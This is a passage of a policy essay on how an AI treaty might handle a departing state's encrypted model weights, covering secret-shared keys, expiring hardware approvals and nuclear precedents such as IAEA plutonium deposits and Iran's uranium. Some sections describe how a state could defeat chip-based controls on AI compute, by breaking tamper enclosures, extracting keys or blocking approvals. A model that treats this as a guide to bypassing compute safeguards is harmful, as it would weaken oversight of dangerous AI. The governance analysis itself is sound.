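These terms would come close to making a key unnecessary. A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban unmonitored clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s have roughly 1.3 terabytes of memory. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up two terabytes, so it would not fit, although a compressed version with one byte per weight would. A state that really had given up every cluster above this size could run such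 a model only slowly, with or without the key.

Article XV does not mention weights or keys either. An agency could argue that a state able to decrypt a dangerous model can deploy it, and that the agency therefore cannot certify the state until someone has dealt with the key. This reading is reasonable but only implied, and the article gives no basis for choosing between keeping the key and destroying it.

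A state usually leaves an arms control treaty in order to do what the treaty forbids, but Article XV allows it to leave only if it first becomes unable to do so. Most governments in this position would presumably refuse to hand over their chips, and the dispute would then be about a breach during the notice period. The drafters seem to expect some resistance, since under the text departing states acknowledge that cooperating helps everyone avoid Protective Actions.

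Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist, that advances in AI could make it less effective, that it would surrender the American lead, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They think a Chinese company might need only about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. A member that had to give 12 months' notice could therefore fall behind a rival outside the treaty before it was free to respond.

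Finke derives a notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four, so Finke recommends four months. This figure depends on the assumptions that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up and that construction does not get faster. It also depends heavily on a single project, since the same reasoning would have produced a notice period of seven months if the quickest construction had taken seven.

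The two drafts set different periods because MIRI wants enough time to disarm the state that is leaving, while Finke wants to protect that state from a competitor. In State A's case, the other members would want the longer period and A the shorter one.

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, citing the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty offers limited support for this. It bound the main naval powers until the end of 1936, and they stayed in for that fixed term. Any of them could end the treaty then or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended at the earliest possible date.

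Finke discusses keys, but not as part of the exit terms. The paper mentions proposals under which members would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. It then makes the pessimistic assumption that no such mechanism exists and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. It does not cover how to respond to a withdrawal that other members consider illegitimate. Finke also rates the "extraordinary events" condition low on accuracy (how well it tracks the real level of risk) and on how easily members could verify that a state had met it. The condition scores well on preserving sovereignty, which is why states might agree to it.

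These exit terms have drawn little outside criticism. Finke observes that work on AI treaties has focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they might end.

### What a key clause would have to settle

A treaty that placed keys with a custodian would need terms that none of these drafts contain, starting with who owns the keys. If A generated the key and handed out the shares, it has a plausible claim to get them back. If the holders generated the key jointly, A never had the whole key and can claim only its own share. The encrypted file is separate property, so A, or the company that trained the model, could still own the file without any right to the key. The treaty would need to make this explicit because national property laws may differ.

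The notice period raises a harder problem because A remains a full member until it ends. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the custodian would have to keep approving A's requests, so a 12-month notice period would give A another year of access while it prepares to leave. The treaty could instead suspend A's access as soon as it gives notice, but still require it to admit inspectors for the full period. A UN panel made a related recommendation for the NPT in 2004, that any notice of withdrawal should prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance. Immediate suspension might lead some states to refuse to join, because they would know that they could lose access to their models on the day they gave notice.

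The treaty would also need a default for when A and the other parties disagree about whether A has validly left. The split key provides one in practice, because nobody can use the key until three holders agree. A would regard this as a decision against it, and could reasonably ask for a ruling from someone other than its opponents. The ruling would have to come before the notice period ran out. International courts rarely rule that quickly, so the clause should specify what happens to the key if the ruling is late.

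Finally, the drafters would have to decide whether a state that has broken the treaty should leave on the same terms as one that has complied. If the terms were the same, a state that had already decided to leave would lose little by cheating first. Joyner, like the UN panel, holds that a state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but this responsibility usually means reparation, which would not secure a model that had already been copied. The clause could instead pause the notice period during an investigation of an alleged breach, much as the nuclear ban treaty does for wars. B, C and D might then make repeated allegations to keep A in the treaty, so the investigation would need a time limit and an independent body to run it.

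## How the lock behaves when a state stops cooperating

A withdrawal clause can settle who is allowed to use the key after state A leaves, but who is able to use it depends on how the members split the key and on what A's chips do when approvals stop arriving. The chips are the weaker part of the lock because they are in A's buildings.

### One share out of five

The curve in the four-state example is one case of a general rule. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, hides the key in a polynomial whose degree is one less than the threshold. For a threshold of t, the polynomial is

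f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

The constant term k is the key, and p is a prime larger than both the key and the number of shares. "Mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. Holder i still receives f(i).

A real key has about 77 digits, but a tiny one shows the method. Suppose the key is 13, p is 31 and the random coefficients are 7 and 2, so that f(x) = 13 + 7x + 2x². The five holders receive the shares in the third column. (The last two columns belong to a later step.)

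| Holder | x | Original share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| D | 4 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Treaty office | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

B, C and D can recover the key without A by calculating 6×4 − 8×21 + 3×11 = −111, which is 13 mod 31. The multipliers 6, −8 and 3 depend only on which holders take part, so they don't need to be secret.

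State A leaves the treaty with its share, the number 22. If B secretly gives A its share, 4, all 31 possible keys remain equally likely. A third share is enough for A to recover the key. With C's share, 21, A can calculate 3×22 − 3×4 + 21 = 75, which is again 13 after dividing by 31 and taking the remainder.

In Shamir's example, a company's cheques need three executives' approval, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. A also needs two, and how hard they are to find depends on who the other holders are. If B is a close ally of A, then in practice A has to persuade only one more holder. The members would therefore have to consider alliances when choosing both the holders and the threshold.

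### Replacing the shares

State A still has its share after it leaves. Shamir observed that a group can delete a departing member's share only if that member makes it inaccessible even to himself. A state can't prove that it has done this, because the share is a number short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. The other holders can instead make A's share obsolete by moving to a new polynomial with the same constant term.

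*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how the remaining holders can replace their shares without anyone reassembling the key. Each holder picks a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 and privately sends every other holder its value at that holder's position. Each holder then adds all these values, including its own, to its old share and erases the old share. Because the added polynomials are all zero at x = 0, where the curve's value is the key, the key stays the same while the rest of the curve changes.

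In the small example, suppose the added polynomials sum to 5x + 9x². The last column of the table gives the new shares. B, C and D still get the right key, since 6×19 − 8×24 + 3×20 = −18, which is 13 mod 31. If A now combines its old share, 22, with the new shares of B and C, it gets 3×22 − 3×19 + 24 = 33, which is 2 mod 31 and therefore the wrong key.

The method was originally a defence against a thief who steals shares over a long period. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. With weekly refreshes, the thief has one week rather than five years to steal enough shares. This would be useful against A long before it withdrew. If A's spies stole B's share one year and C's the next, the two shares would belong to different curves and would not combine.

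Refreshing the shares protects much less against holders who deliberately help A. The old curve still has the key as its constant term, so if B and C kept their old shares, 4 and 21, and gave them to A, A would recover the key, 13, as before. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a paper on splitting the keys used for digital signatures, describes old shares as "useless" after a refresh, which is true for someone who has too few of them.

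For this reason *Pivot* (2026), which describes a refresh for another threshold scheme, requires honest servers to erase their old shares and temporary data once the new shares are active. In a treaty, this means relying on B's honesty, because nobody can check that it has erased every copy of its old share. Even if B has no plan to help A at the time, its government could keep the old share as a precaution, and a successor friendlier to A could hand it over years later.

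In *Pivot*'s protocol, the servers keep using the old shares until they switch to a new set. They must agree on one new set and never mix old shares with new ones. If D considered A's withdrawal invalid and refused to take part, the refresh might stall, and A's share would still work with the others.

The refresh also reduces the number of holders the custodian can lose. Before A left, any two of the five holders could disappear or refuse to cooperate, and the other three could still use the key. With four holders and the same threshold of three, the custodian can lose only one. If D also left, any one of the remaining three could block use of the key. They could issue new shares with a threshold of two, but A would then need to win over only two of them to get the key used.

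Re-encrypting the model under a new key protects only copies that A has not yet received, such as a later version. A still has the old ciphertext on its own disks, and the old key still opens it. To stop A from decrypting it, the holders would have to make sure that three old shares were never combined again, which in practice means destroying the old key.

The key can also escape the custodian's control when it is used. In Shamir's example, the cheque-signing machine combines three cards into a temporary copy of the key and later destroys the copy. If the custodian unlocked A's model in this way on a machine in A's data centre, the whole key would have been on A's territory, and changing the shares afterwards would not help. Herzberg and colleagues mention an alternative in which the holders each do part of a calculation with their own share and never assemble the key. This protects the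 custodian's main key, but A's chips must still receive enough to decrypt the model, so once A has started running it, the lock is only as secure as the chips.

### Approvals that expire

Petrie and colleagues point out that the custodian can't reliably stop A's chips by sending them a command, because a chip's owner can block messages sent to it. The only dependable way to turn the chips off is to make them require a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

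*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion to the flexHEG design, describes how a group of states could run such a system. The scheme controls the rules a chip enforces, not the key to a particular model, but a custodian could tie its approval of a model to the same mechanism.

The manufacturer loads each guarantee processor with the public keys of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The processor then accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each update specifies a lifetime, which the chip measures with an internal clock. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and give three months as an example for normal use. If no new update arrives before the lifetime ends, the chip locks down or falls back on more restrictive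 baseline rules.

The lifetime of an approval limits how long a departing state can keep using the model after its membership ends. If the custodian renews A's approval for three months on the day before A's exit takes effect, A can use the model for almost three months as a non-member. The members could prevent this by requiring any approval issued during the notice period to expire by the end of that period. Even without such a rule, monthly approvals would limit the overrun to a month, but they would require twelve renewals a year instead of four, and each renewal could fail or lead to a dispute.

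Aarne and Petrie let a smaller group of approvers extend the lifetime of the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. In the simplest version, one signature is enough. This would be a serious mistake in a key treaty where A is an approver, because A could keep extending its own approval forever. If an extension needed a majority of the four states, A would have to persuade two others, the same number it needs for the key.

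Aarne and Petrie also worry that an approver might publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which version they are running and reject earlier ones, but the state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and therefore couldn't report. Another option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this option to further research.

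The list of approvers was loaded onto the chips at the factory. If changing it takes an update that every approver signs, A could block its own removal by refusing to sign. To avoid this, the members could write the first version of the rules to let the other approvers remove a state once its withdrawal takes effect. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that limit later rules technically difficult, although a rule for removing a named signatory is presumably easier to specify than most. The members would still have to agree that A had left.

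### Fail closed or fail open

If a lock fails open, the model stays usable when approvals stop, so A could keep using it just by disconnecting its chips from the custodian. If the lock fails closed, the model becomes unusable when approvals stop, so only this version restrains A.

But the same setting also applies to the members who stay. A lock that fails closed would stop B's model if the treaty office lost power, a war cut the cables, or negotiations over new rules ran past the deadline. The more a country relies on the model, the more damage this would do, and the more reason its government has to insist on a lock that fails open, or to keep a way to bypass it.

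One compromise is to set baseline rules under which chips would always allow some computations, whatever the approvers did. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a "bill of rights". They could allow computations on clusters too small to be dangerous, or particular programs that the authorities had already signed as safe. After A's approval expired, its chips could still run weather simulations, for example, but not the locked model. Petrie and colleagues consider such rules technically very challenging, partly because it is hard to force users to update the baseline, so a loophole could be permanent.

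A would also keep the locked model after leaving if the authorities had signed it as irrevocably safe, which would put it on the list of things that chips always allow. Petrie and colleagues warn against approving models this way too quickly, because a model's dangers may become clear only long after people start using it. But they also present irrevocable access as a benefit, because a leading state could reassure a rival by letting the rival run the leader's model privately on its own chips, with no way to take the model back. A government in A's position would prefer this to access that the others could end, and might refuse to join without it. The members would then have to choose between offering A enough to join and keeping a lock that still worked when A left.

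A lock that fails closed also gives power to anyone who can delay a renewal. If every approver must sign, one of them can stop everybody's chips by not signing. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous version, in which an approver bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign renewals for anyone else, so the other states' chips shut down while its own keep running. A could try this during its notice period, when it would still have full membership rights, and the states that had obeyed the treaty would lose their models first.

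Letting a majority extend the existing rules would stop A from doing this alone. This works less well in a small group, because with three approvers and a majority of two, any two can force concessions from the third.

Major states are also unlikely to accept a system in which the others can outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect them to insist on a power to block new rules, and they would probably want the same power over a key. Shamir's method allows for this, since a holder can have several shares. With five shares and a threshold of three, however, a state needs three shares to block the others, which is also enough to use the key alone. If the members raise the threshold to four and give A two of the five shares, A can block the others but can't use the key alone. If A then leaves with its two shares, the others have only three and can't use the key either. A's veto therefore also lets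 it lock the others out by leaving, unless they prepare for this in advance.

Some people might welcome a universal veto because, as Aarne and Petrie note, it would ensure that AI development went ahead only with the consent of every major state. They also note that the veto would be more practical if it covered only the chips used for research. Chips that only run finished models could keep operating under baseline rules. That would protect the members' everyday services, but it would also let A keep running its existing models after it left.

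Aarne and Petrie also have doubts about enforcement by chips in general. They conclude that an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If the chips only report, a state that discovers a rival cheating can drop its own restraint immediately, but if they enforce the rules, the state must first find a way to free its own chips. That delay gives a rival that has prepared in secret a head start. This objection has less force against key custody than against their own scheme, because B, C and D together have enough shares to unlock their models without A. It still applies if their chips also require A's signature.

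### The day A leaves

On the day of exit, A's chips may well have the decrypted model in memory. A chip that fails closed stops computing when the approval expires, but whether it also erases the weights and the key that decrypted them matters at least as much. If it does, A has to break into the chip before the approval expires. Otherwise, A can take as long as it wants to extract the key.

Erasing the keys may not be enough. State A could have recorded the encrypted message that delivered the model key to the chip. If the chip's permanent private key opens that message, A could extract the private key years later and decrypt the recording. Engineers can prevent this by creating a temporary pair of keys for each delivery and deleting it afterwards. A custody treaty would need to specify both erasure and temporary key pairs before any chip received a model key, since nobody could add these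 precautions after A had left.

Attackers with prolonged physical access have defeated secure hardware before. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets different standards for two kinds of attacker. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering may deter attackers who want to avoid detection, as long as someone inspects it. If attackers don't care about being detected, the chip must wipe its secrets and permanently disable itself before they can reach the keys or bypass the rules. A state may stop caring about detection as soon as it gives notice that it is leaving the treaty.

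Present hardware does not reliably meet the higher standard. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older model from one of the manufacturers. They judge that a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Adapting such an enclosure to AI chips is also difficult. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. The tamper sensors also need a battery to keep working when someone cuts the power.

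A high cost per device would strongly deter A from breaking thousands of chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a state may need to compromise only one to get a powerful model out, whereas a large illegal training run would need many. Random checks are much less useful when only one chip is compromised. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand finished chips at the factory, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one in a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised chip. The same arithmetic would apply to inspectors who tested a random sample of the chips in A's data centre.

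Inspectors can still do much to make up for chips with weak security. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and look for damage to the enclosures, however weak the chips' own defences are. Aarne and Petrie think that some inspections would be necessary even if the chips enforced the rules themselves. The less secure the chips are, the more the treaty depends on inspectors, and the more it loses if A expels them. North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out six days after it began cutting the seals at Yongbyon.

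Remote monitoring would not replace inspectors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that stops sending it. After state A left the treaty, the custodian would notice missing signals but could not send anyone to investigate. If every chip in the data centre stopped signalling at once, A might have started breaking into them or might just have unplugged the network.

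Expiring approvals do have one advantage over inspectors in that they also work on chips nobody can find. Aarne and Petrie discuss a state that claims to have lost some of its chips but may have moved them to a secret site. If the custodian stops renewing the approvals for those chips, the chips will shut down wherever they are, unless someone has broken their locks.

The members could also have the approvals run out while the inspectors are still there. Under a 12-month notice period, A's approvals could end after nine months, leaving inspectors three months to check that the chips had erased their keys. If A refused to admit the inspectors, it would be breaking the treaty while still a member. If the notice period were only three months, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last approval also ran for three months, the inspectors would have no time for the checks.

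## Returning the keys to the departing state

If the lock on its chips holds, A leaves the treaty with an encrypted model and one of the key's five shares. The other members could still decide to restore A's access to the model. With two more shares, A could decrypt it on any chips. Alternatively, the custodian could keep the key and send A's existing chips an approval that never expires. As long as those chips resisted tampering, A could run the model only on them, so it would presumably insist on the key.

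### The case for return

A built the model and paid for its training. A agreed to the lock in exchange for similar restraint by B, C and D. Once that bargain has ended, those states have a weak claim to keep restraining A.

A state is also more likely to join the treaty if it knows it can get its model back. Suppose it values the model at $200 billion and expects a one-in-ten chance of having to leave someday. If leaving means losing the model, joining has an expected cost of $20 billion, and membership has to be worth more than that. If the state is sure to recover the model a year after giving notice, it risks losing only a year's use. The real difference is probably larger, because the state is most likely to leave in a crisis, when it would value the model most.

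A guaranteed return also gives A less reason to hide a plaintext copy as insurance against losing the key. Because A would get the key back anyway, it would gain less by breaking into its chips during the notice period, so it might let the inspectors stay until the end. But some states would want a secret copy to cheat while remaining members, and a promise of return would do little to discourage them.

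### The custodian as a waiting room

The main objection is that A could join, benefit while its rivals held back, and then collect its key whenever it chose. Governments have the same worry about the NPT, but a returned key would make such an exit faster. North Korea needed months to reprocess its fuel rods, whereas A could probably have its model running within a day.

The members also can't undo the release of a key, because A can use it to decrypt the model and store copies wherever it likes. If they withhold the key by mistake, they can send it as soon as they realize, and A has lost only the time in between. This is a strong reason to withhold the key while the facts are in dispute, although a few weeks' delay could seriously harm A if it were at war.

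How much the objection matters depends on why the members locked the model. If they think it would be dangerous in anyone's hands, as MIRI believes superintelligence would be, returning the key defeats the purpose of the treaty. If they locked it to keep any rival from getting ahead, they might accept returning the key as long as they had enough time to prepare.

### Deposited plutonium

Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute has set a rule on deposit and return since 1956. It covers plutonium and similar material that a state recovers or produces in a project under the agency's safeguards. The state may keep what it needs for research or for reactors it has specified. The agency can require the state to deposit the rest, to prevent stockpiling, but the agency must return the deposit "promptly" when the state asks.

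The Statute allows a state to get its plutonium back only for use on the original terms, which are peaceful purposes and continuing safeguards. A state that wanted the plutonium to escape inspection could not rely on this rule, so it is only a limited precedent for giving A its key. The closest equivalent in a key treaty would be to return A's key while A continued to accept the treaty's limits on using the model.

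If a state breaks its undertakings and fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Statute also allows the agency's board to call on the state to return materials that the agency or another member supplied. The same power would not help a key custodian, because A could return the key and keep a copy.

*Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) connects Article XII.A.5 to governments' later attempts to turn it into a working system. In December 1978 the agency's director general convened a group of experts to design an international plutonium store. A British minister told parliament in 1982 that the aim was "full implementation" of the Statute (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 March 1982 vol 20 c156W*, 1982).

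The experts spent three years on a single scheme. Early in 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original (de Montmollin, 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The experts sent all three to the agency's board without recommending any of them. Turrentine (1983), an American arms control official, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants "broke ranks", and was already asking how to keep the idea alive, but no such store followed.

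The terms of release probably contributed to the failure, though it is hard to say how much. An earlier article in the IAEA's bulletin had called for a non-discriminatory system to regulate the release of plutonium for both export and domestic use, so release was part of the idea from the start. The three schemes differed in how restrictive they were, and depositors probably care most about when they can get their material back. But a scheme can also be strict about which plutonium a state must deposit or who inspects it, so these differences do not by themselves show that release was the cause.

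Britain's exit from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, went more smoothly. Under the Euratom treaty, the community formally owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil programmes, while the companies and public bodies that lawfully held the material had an unlimited right to use it. Britain left in January 2020, and at the end of that year the withdrawal agreement transferred ownership of the material in Britain to whoever had the right to use it. A treaty on model keys could likewise separate ownership from use, and specify in advance who would own the key after an exit.

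The Euratom case is weak evidence that states would return something dangerous to a country they feared. The material was already on British soil, so nobody had to hand it over. Britain had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, was staying in the NPT and had agreed replacement safeguards with the IAEA. So Euratom's other members risked very little by giving up ownership.

### Iran's enriched uranium

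Negotiators have recently discussed a return clause for Iran's enriched uranium, where the stakes are much higher. Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Power stations usually need only 3–5 percent. The United States wants the material out of Iran's control, and Iran wants protection in case the United States abandons a deal, as it did in 2018.

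Under that 2015 deal, Russia took enriched uranium from Iran in exchange for uranium concentrate, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Attempting to Shape Future of Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes. By April 2025, American representatives were again suggesting that enriched uranium be stored in a third country, such as Russia. That month, a senior Iranian official asked for "watertight guarantees" that President Trump would not leave a new agreement, according to The New Arab's *Iran wants guarantees Trump will not quit a new nuclear pact*.

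Several of the ideas that followed would have given Iran something in return for the uranium it sent away. Iran's UN ambassador said in June 2025 that Iran would export its stockpile under a new agreement if it received yellowcake, a form of uranium concentrate, in exchange (Firstpost, 2025). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, offered to process the uranium and said the product could go back to Iran's nuclear energy facilities, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia proposes removing enriched uranium from Iran*. In April 2026, Washington considered paying for the stockpile (Axios, *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran*, 2026).

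A custodian could offer the departing state money or a less capable model instead of the key. This might satisfy a state that mainly wanted the model's economic benefits. A state leaving because it feared a rival would find money a poor replacement, and would probably reject a weaker model too.

In May 2026 Iran reportedly offered to dilute part of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country, but wanted guarantees that the transferred uranium would be returned if negotiations failed or Washington later quit the agreement. AFP's *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026) attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal report, which did not name the third country. Iran's semi-official Tasnim agency said the Journal's account of the nuclear proposals was "not true", according to NDTV's *Iran Made A '3rd Country' Offer On Uranium Stockpile To US*.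 Trump rejected Iran's response as a whole without giving details, so it is unclear whether the demand for guarantees affected his decision.

If the report is accurate, the two conditions for return would have differed in how easily Iran could trigger them. An American exit would have been easy to recognise, and Iran could not have caused it alone. But Iran could have made negotiations fail by refusing to compromise, and then asked for its uranium. A key treaty would have the same problem if it promised A its key whenever talks broke down.

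Choosing a custodian was also a problem. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear adviser at the environmental group Bellona, argued that Iran could trust Russia more than it trusted Washington, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Can Take Iran's Enriched Uranium. Will That Happen?* (2026). But American officials had ruled Russia out. A spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry had said in February that the offer stood but that the stockpile belonged to Iran, as Tiền Phong's *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga* reported. That may have reassured Tehran but was unlikely to have had the same effect on Washington. A split key has an advantage here because the members can divide it among rivals and don't need one state that everyone trusts.

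By late 2026 a transfer looked unlikely. The June memorandum between Iran and the United States required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). In September Iran proposed diluting the 60 percent stockpile and then sending it to a third party, according to sources cited in The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). At the end of October, ANI (2026) described a draft that also included transfer to an agreed third country, with dilution as an alternative.

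In November, however, Iran's security chief, Rezaei, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of the material and had told Moscow so. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also ruled out sending it abroad but thought the two sides could find a formula, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile, according to a report cited in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi asked what an agreement was worth if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed.

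Diluting Iran's uranium gives other states some protection without destroying the material, because Iran would need time and equipment to enrich it again. A treaty on model keys could not easily copy this compromise, because A can either decrypt the model with what the custodian returns or it can't.

### Recovery as a deterrent

Letting A recover its model seems to be a concession that the other members make to get A to join, but it could also help enforce the treaty. In 1995 Michael Mazarr, an American security analyst, proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. The nuclear powers would take their weapons apart but keep the ability to rebuild them. A government would know that secretly keeping a few bombs would give it only a brief advantage, because its rivals could soon rearm.

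Critics doubted this would be stable. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought existing weapons deterred war more reliably than the ability to build them. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 2009 about a world without nuclear weapons, imagined many countries with plans to rearm at short notice. In a crisis, each would fear that another had already started rearming, and the first to finish might be tempted to attack the rest.

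Every member could unlock its model in about a day, so A would gain little by starting a few hours early, whereas a state that began rebuilding dismantled nuclear bombs a month early might gain a great deal. But the shorter delay would leave diplomats less time to calm a crisis, and a mutual restart might not be stable even if everyone received their keys at once. Deterrence would also depend on how good the models were. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with many, but B's old model might do little to deter A if A's were much better.

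### Four rules for return

The members could write a rule for return in at least four ways. In each case below, A's approvals stop when it gives notice, so the model stays locked until the keys are returned.

| Rule | What A receives | When | What B, C and D can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at the end of notice | Its whole key | The day its membership ends | Prepare for A to have the model, or offer it terms to stay |
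| Return in good standing | Its whole key if it has complied, otherwise nothing | The end of notice, once inspectors have reported | Inspect A and keep their shares until the report |
| Return after another member's breach | Its whole key if B, C or D broke the treaty first | After a finding against that member | Answer the accusation and keep A's model locked |
| Return to all | Its own key, while every other member receives its own | One agreed day after A gives notice | Prepare to unlock their own models on that day |

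Returning the key at the end of the notice period is the easiest rule to apply, because nobody has to judge A's conduct. The rule's value to the other members depends on how long that period is. In 12 months they might train better models and strengthen their computer security, but in three months they could do much less. The rule gives A no extra reason to comply while it is a member, since A would get its key back on the same day whether or not it had cheated.

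A would have its own worry, because it would need two other holders to send their shares. If they refused, A could make a legal complaint but would still not have the model. It might therefore ask for a rule requiring the treaty office and a neutral state to release their shares on a fixed date. That would make the return more likely, though both could still refuse under pressure from B, C or D.

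Returning the keys only if A is in good standing is closer to the IAEA's rule and gives A a reason to comply until it leaves. However, it is hard to decide who should bear the burden of proof. A dispute like the one over North Korea's undeclared plutonium could keep A's model locked for years if A had to prove that it had complied. But if the other states had to prove a breach, A could recover the model by hiding its cheating well. A deadline for the inspectors would prevent endless delay, but the treaty would still have to specify whether A gets its keys back if the question is unresolved by then.

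Good conduct before the exit is also weak evidence of what A will do afterwards. The members could require A to accept continued inspections and limits on the model's use in exchange for the key, as the IAEA does for returned plutonium. A state leaving over costs or a political quarrel might agree, but one leaving to use the model freely would refuse, or agree and then break the promise.

A state that mostly feared being cheated would most want a rule that returned its key after another member's breach. If A accused B, B should not help decide the case, so A would need two of the remaining three holders (C, D and the treaty office) to accept its evidence. If C were B's ally, A would have to convince both D and the office. During the investigation, B could keep running a banned model while A's stayed locked. The members could avoid a long investigation by returning keys only after events that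 nobody could dispute, such as an announced withdrawal or the expulsion of inspectors. But then a secret breach, which A has most reason to fear, would not release the key.

Return to all applies Mazarr's idea most directly, because A could not leave with a model while its rivals' models stayed locked. It would also let one state end the restraint for everyone. If D had no powerful model, it would receive nothing useful and would face three unlocked models instead of none. B and C might prefer to keep their own models locked if they thought running them was dangerous, but they would be under great pressure to unlock them once A had its key.

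The way the members split the keys makes this rule less equal in practice. Suppose each state's model has its own key, split in the same way as A's. B, C and D could then unlock their own models on the agreed day and leave A's locked. To prevent this, the members could give each state two of the five shares in its own key, so that it needed only one other holder. A could then be more confident of getting its model back, but A and one friendly government could also unlock it years before A gave notice.

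## Withholding or destroying the keys

The other holders could keep their shares of A's key indefinitely or destroy them. Either choice would leave A with a file it can't read. But if the shares still exist, A might recover the model someday, and so might anyone else who obtains the file and enough shares.

### What a departing state may keep

The case for withholding is that a state should not keep what it gained under a promise it has renounced. The United States made this argument in 2005, at the first NPT review conference after North Korea's exit. Its delegate said in *NPT Article X* (Horn 2005) that other countries had supplied NPT members with nuclear technology because those members had promised not to build weapons and had accepted inspections. Horn argued that a state that renounced these commitments was no longer entitled to the benefits it had gained from them.

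Horn proposed that suppliers seek a halt to the use of the exported material and equipment, and then their elimination or return. She said suppliers should reserve this right in their agreements with each buyer, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries with common export rules, could add a "right of return" to its guidelines. She also thought a notice of withdrawal was enough reason to suspend further supplies.

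The United States held that leaving the NPT should have consequences. In a 2007 paper that Joyner quotes, it conceded that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a state from withdrawing, even for frivolous reasons. A key treaty could take the same approach by letting A leave but allowing the other states to stop unlocking A's model.

Bunn and Timerbaev record that Russia told the 2005 conference it wanted states to take more responsibility for a decision to leave, but without revising the NPT. The remaining options were action by the UN Security Council and terms in export contracts. In September 2009 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1887, in which it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay. The resolution urged exporters to require that safeguards continue on supplied items even if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It also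 encouraged them to reserve the right to demand the items back. The resolution left the decision to exporters, so a buyer is bound only if its contract includes these terms.

Since 1978, American law has required buyers of American nuclear exports to guarantee that safeguards will continue for as long as they control the exports, even if the supply agreement ends. For buyers without nuclear weapons, the agreement must generally also let the United States demand the exports back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards.

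Terms like these would have had little effect on North Korea. The Soviet Union gave it a research reactor and fuel in the 1960s, but North Korea later learned to mine and refine its own uranium and to build its own reactors and separation plant, as Bunn and Timerbaev describe. No supplier could have demanded the return of the reactor that produced the 8,000 fuel rods. After North Korea expelled the inspectors, the IAEA could not apply even the older 1977 safeguards agreement, which should have survived the exit.

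### The 2026 review conference

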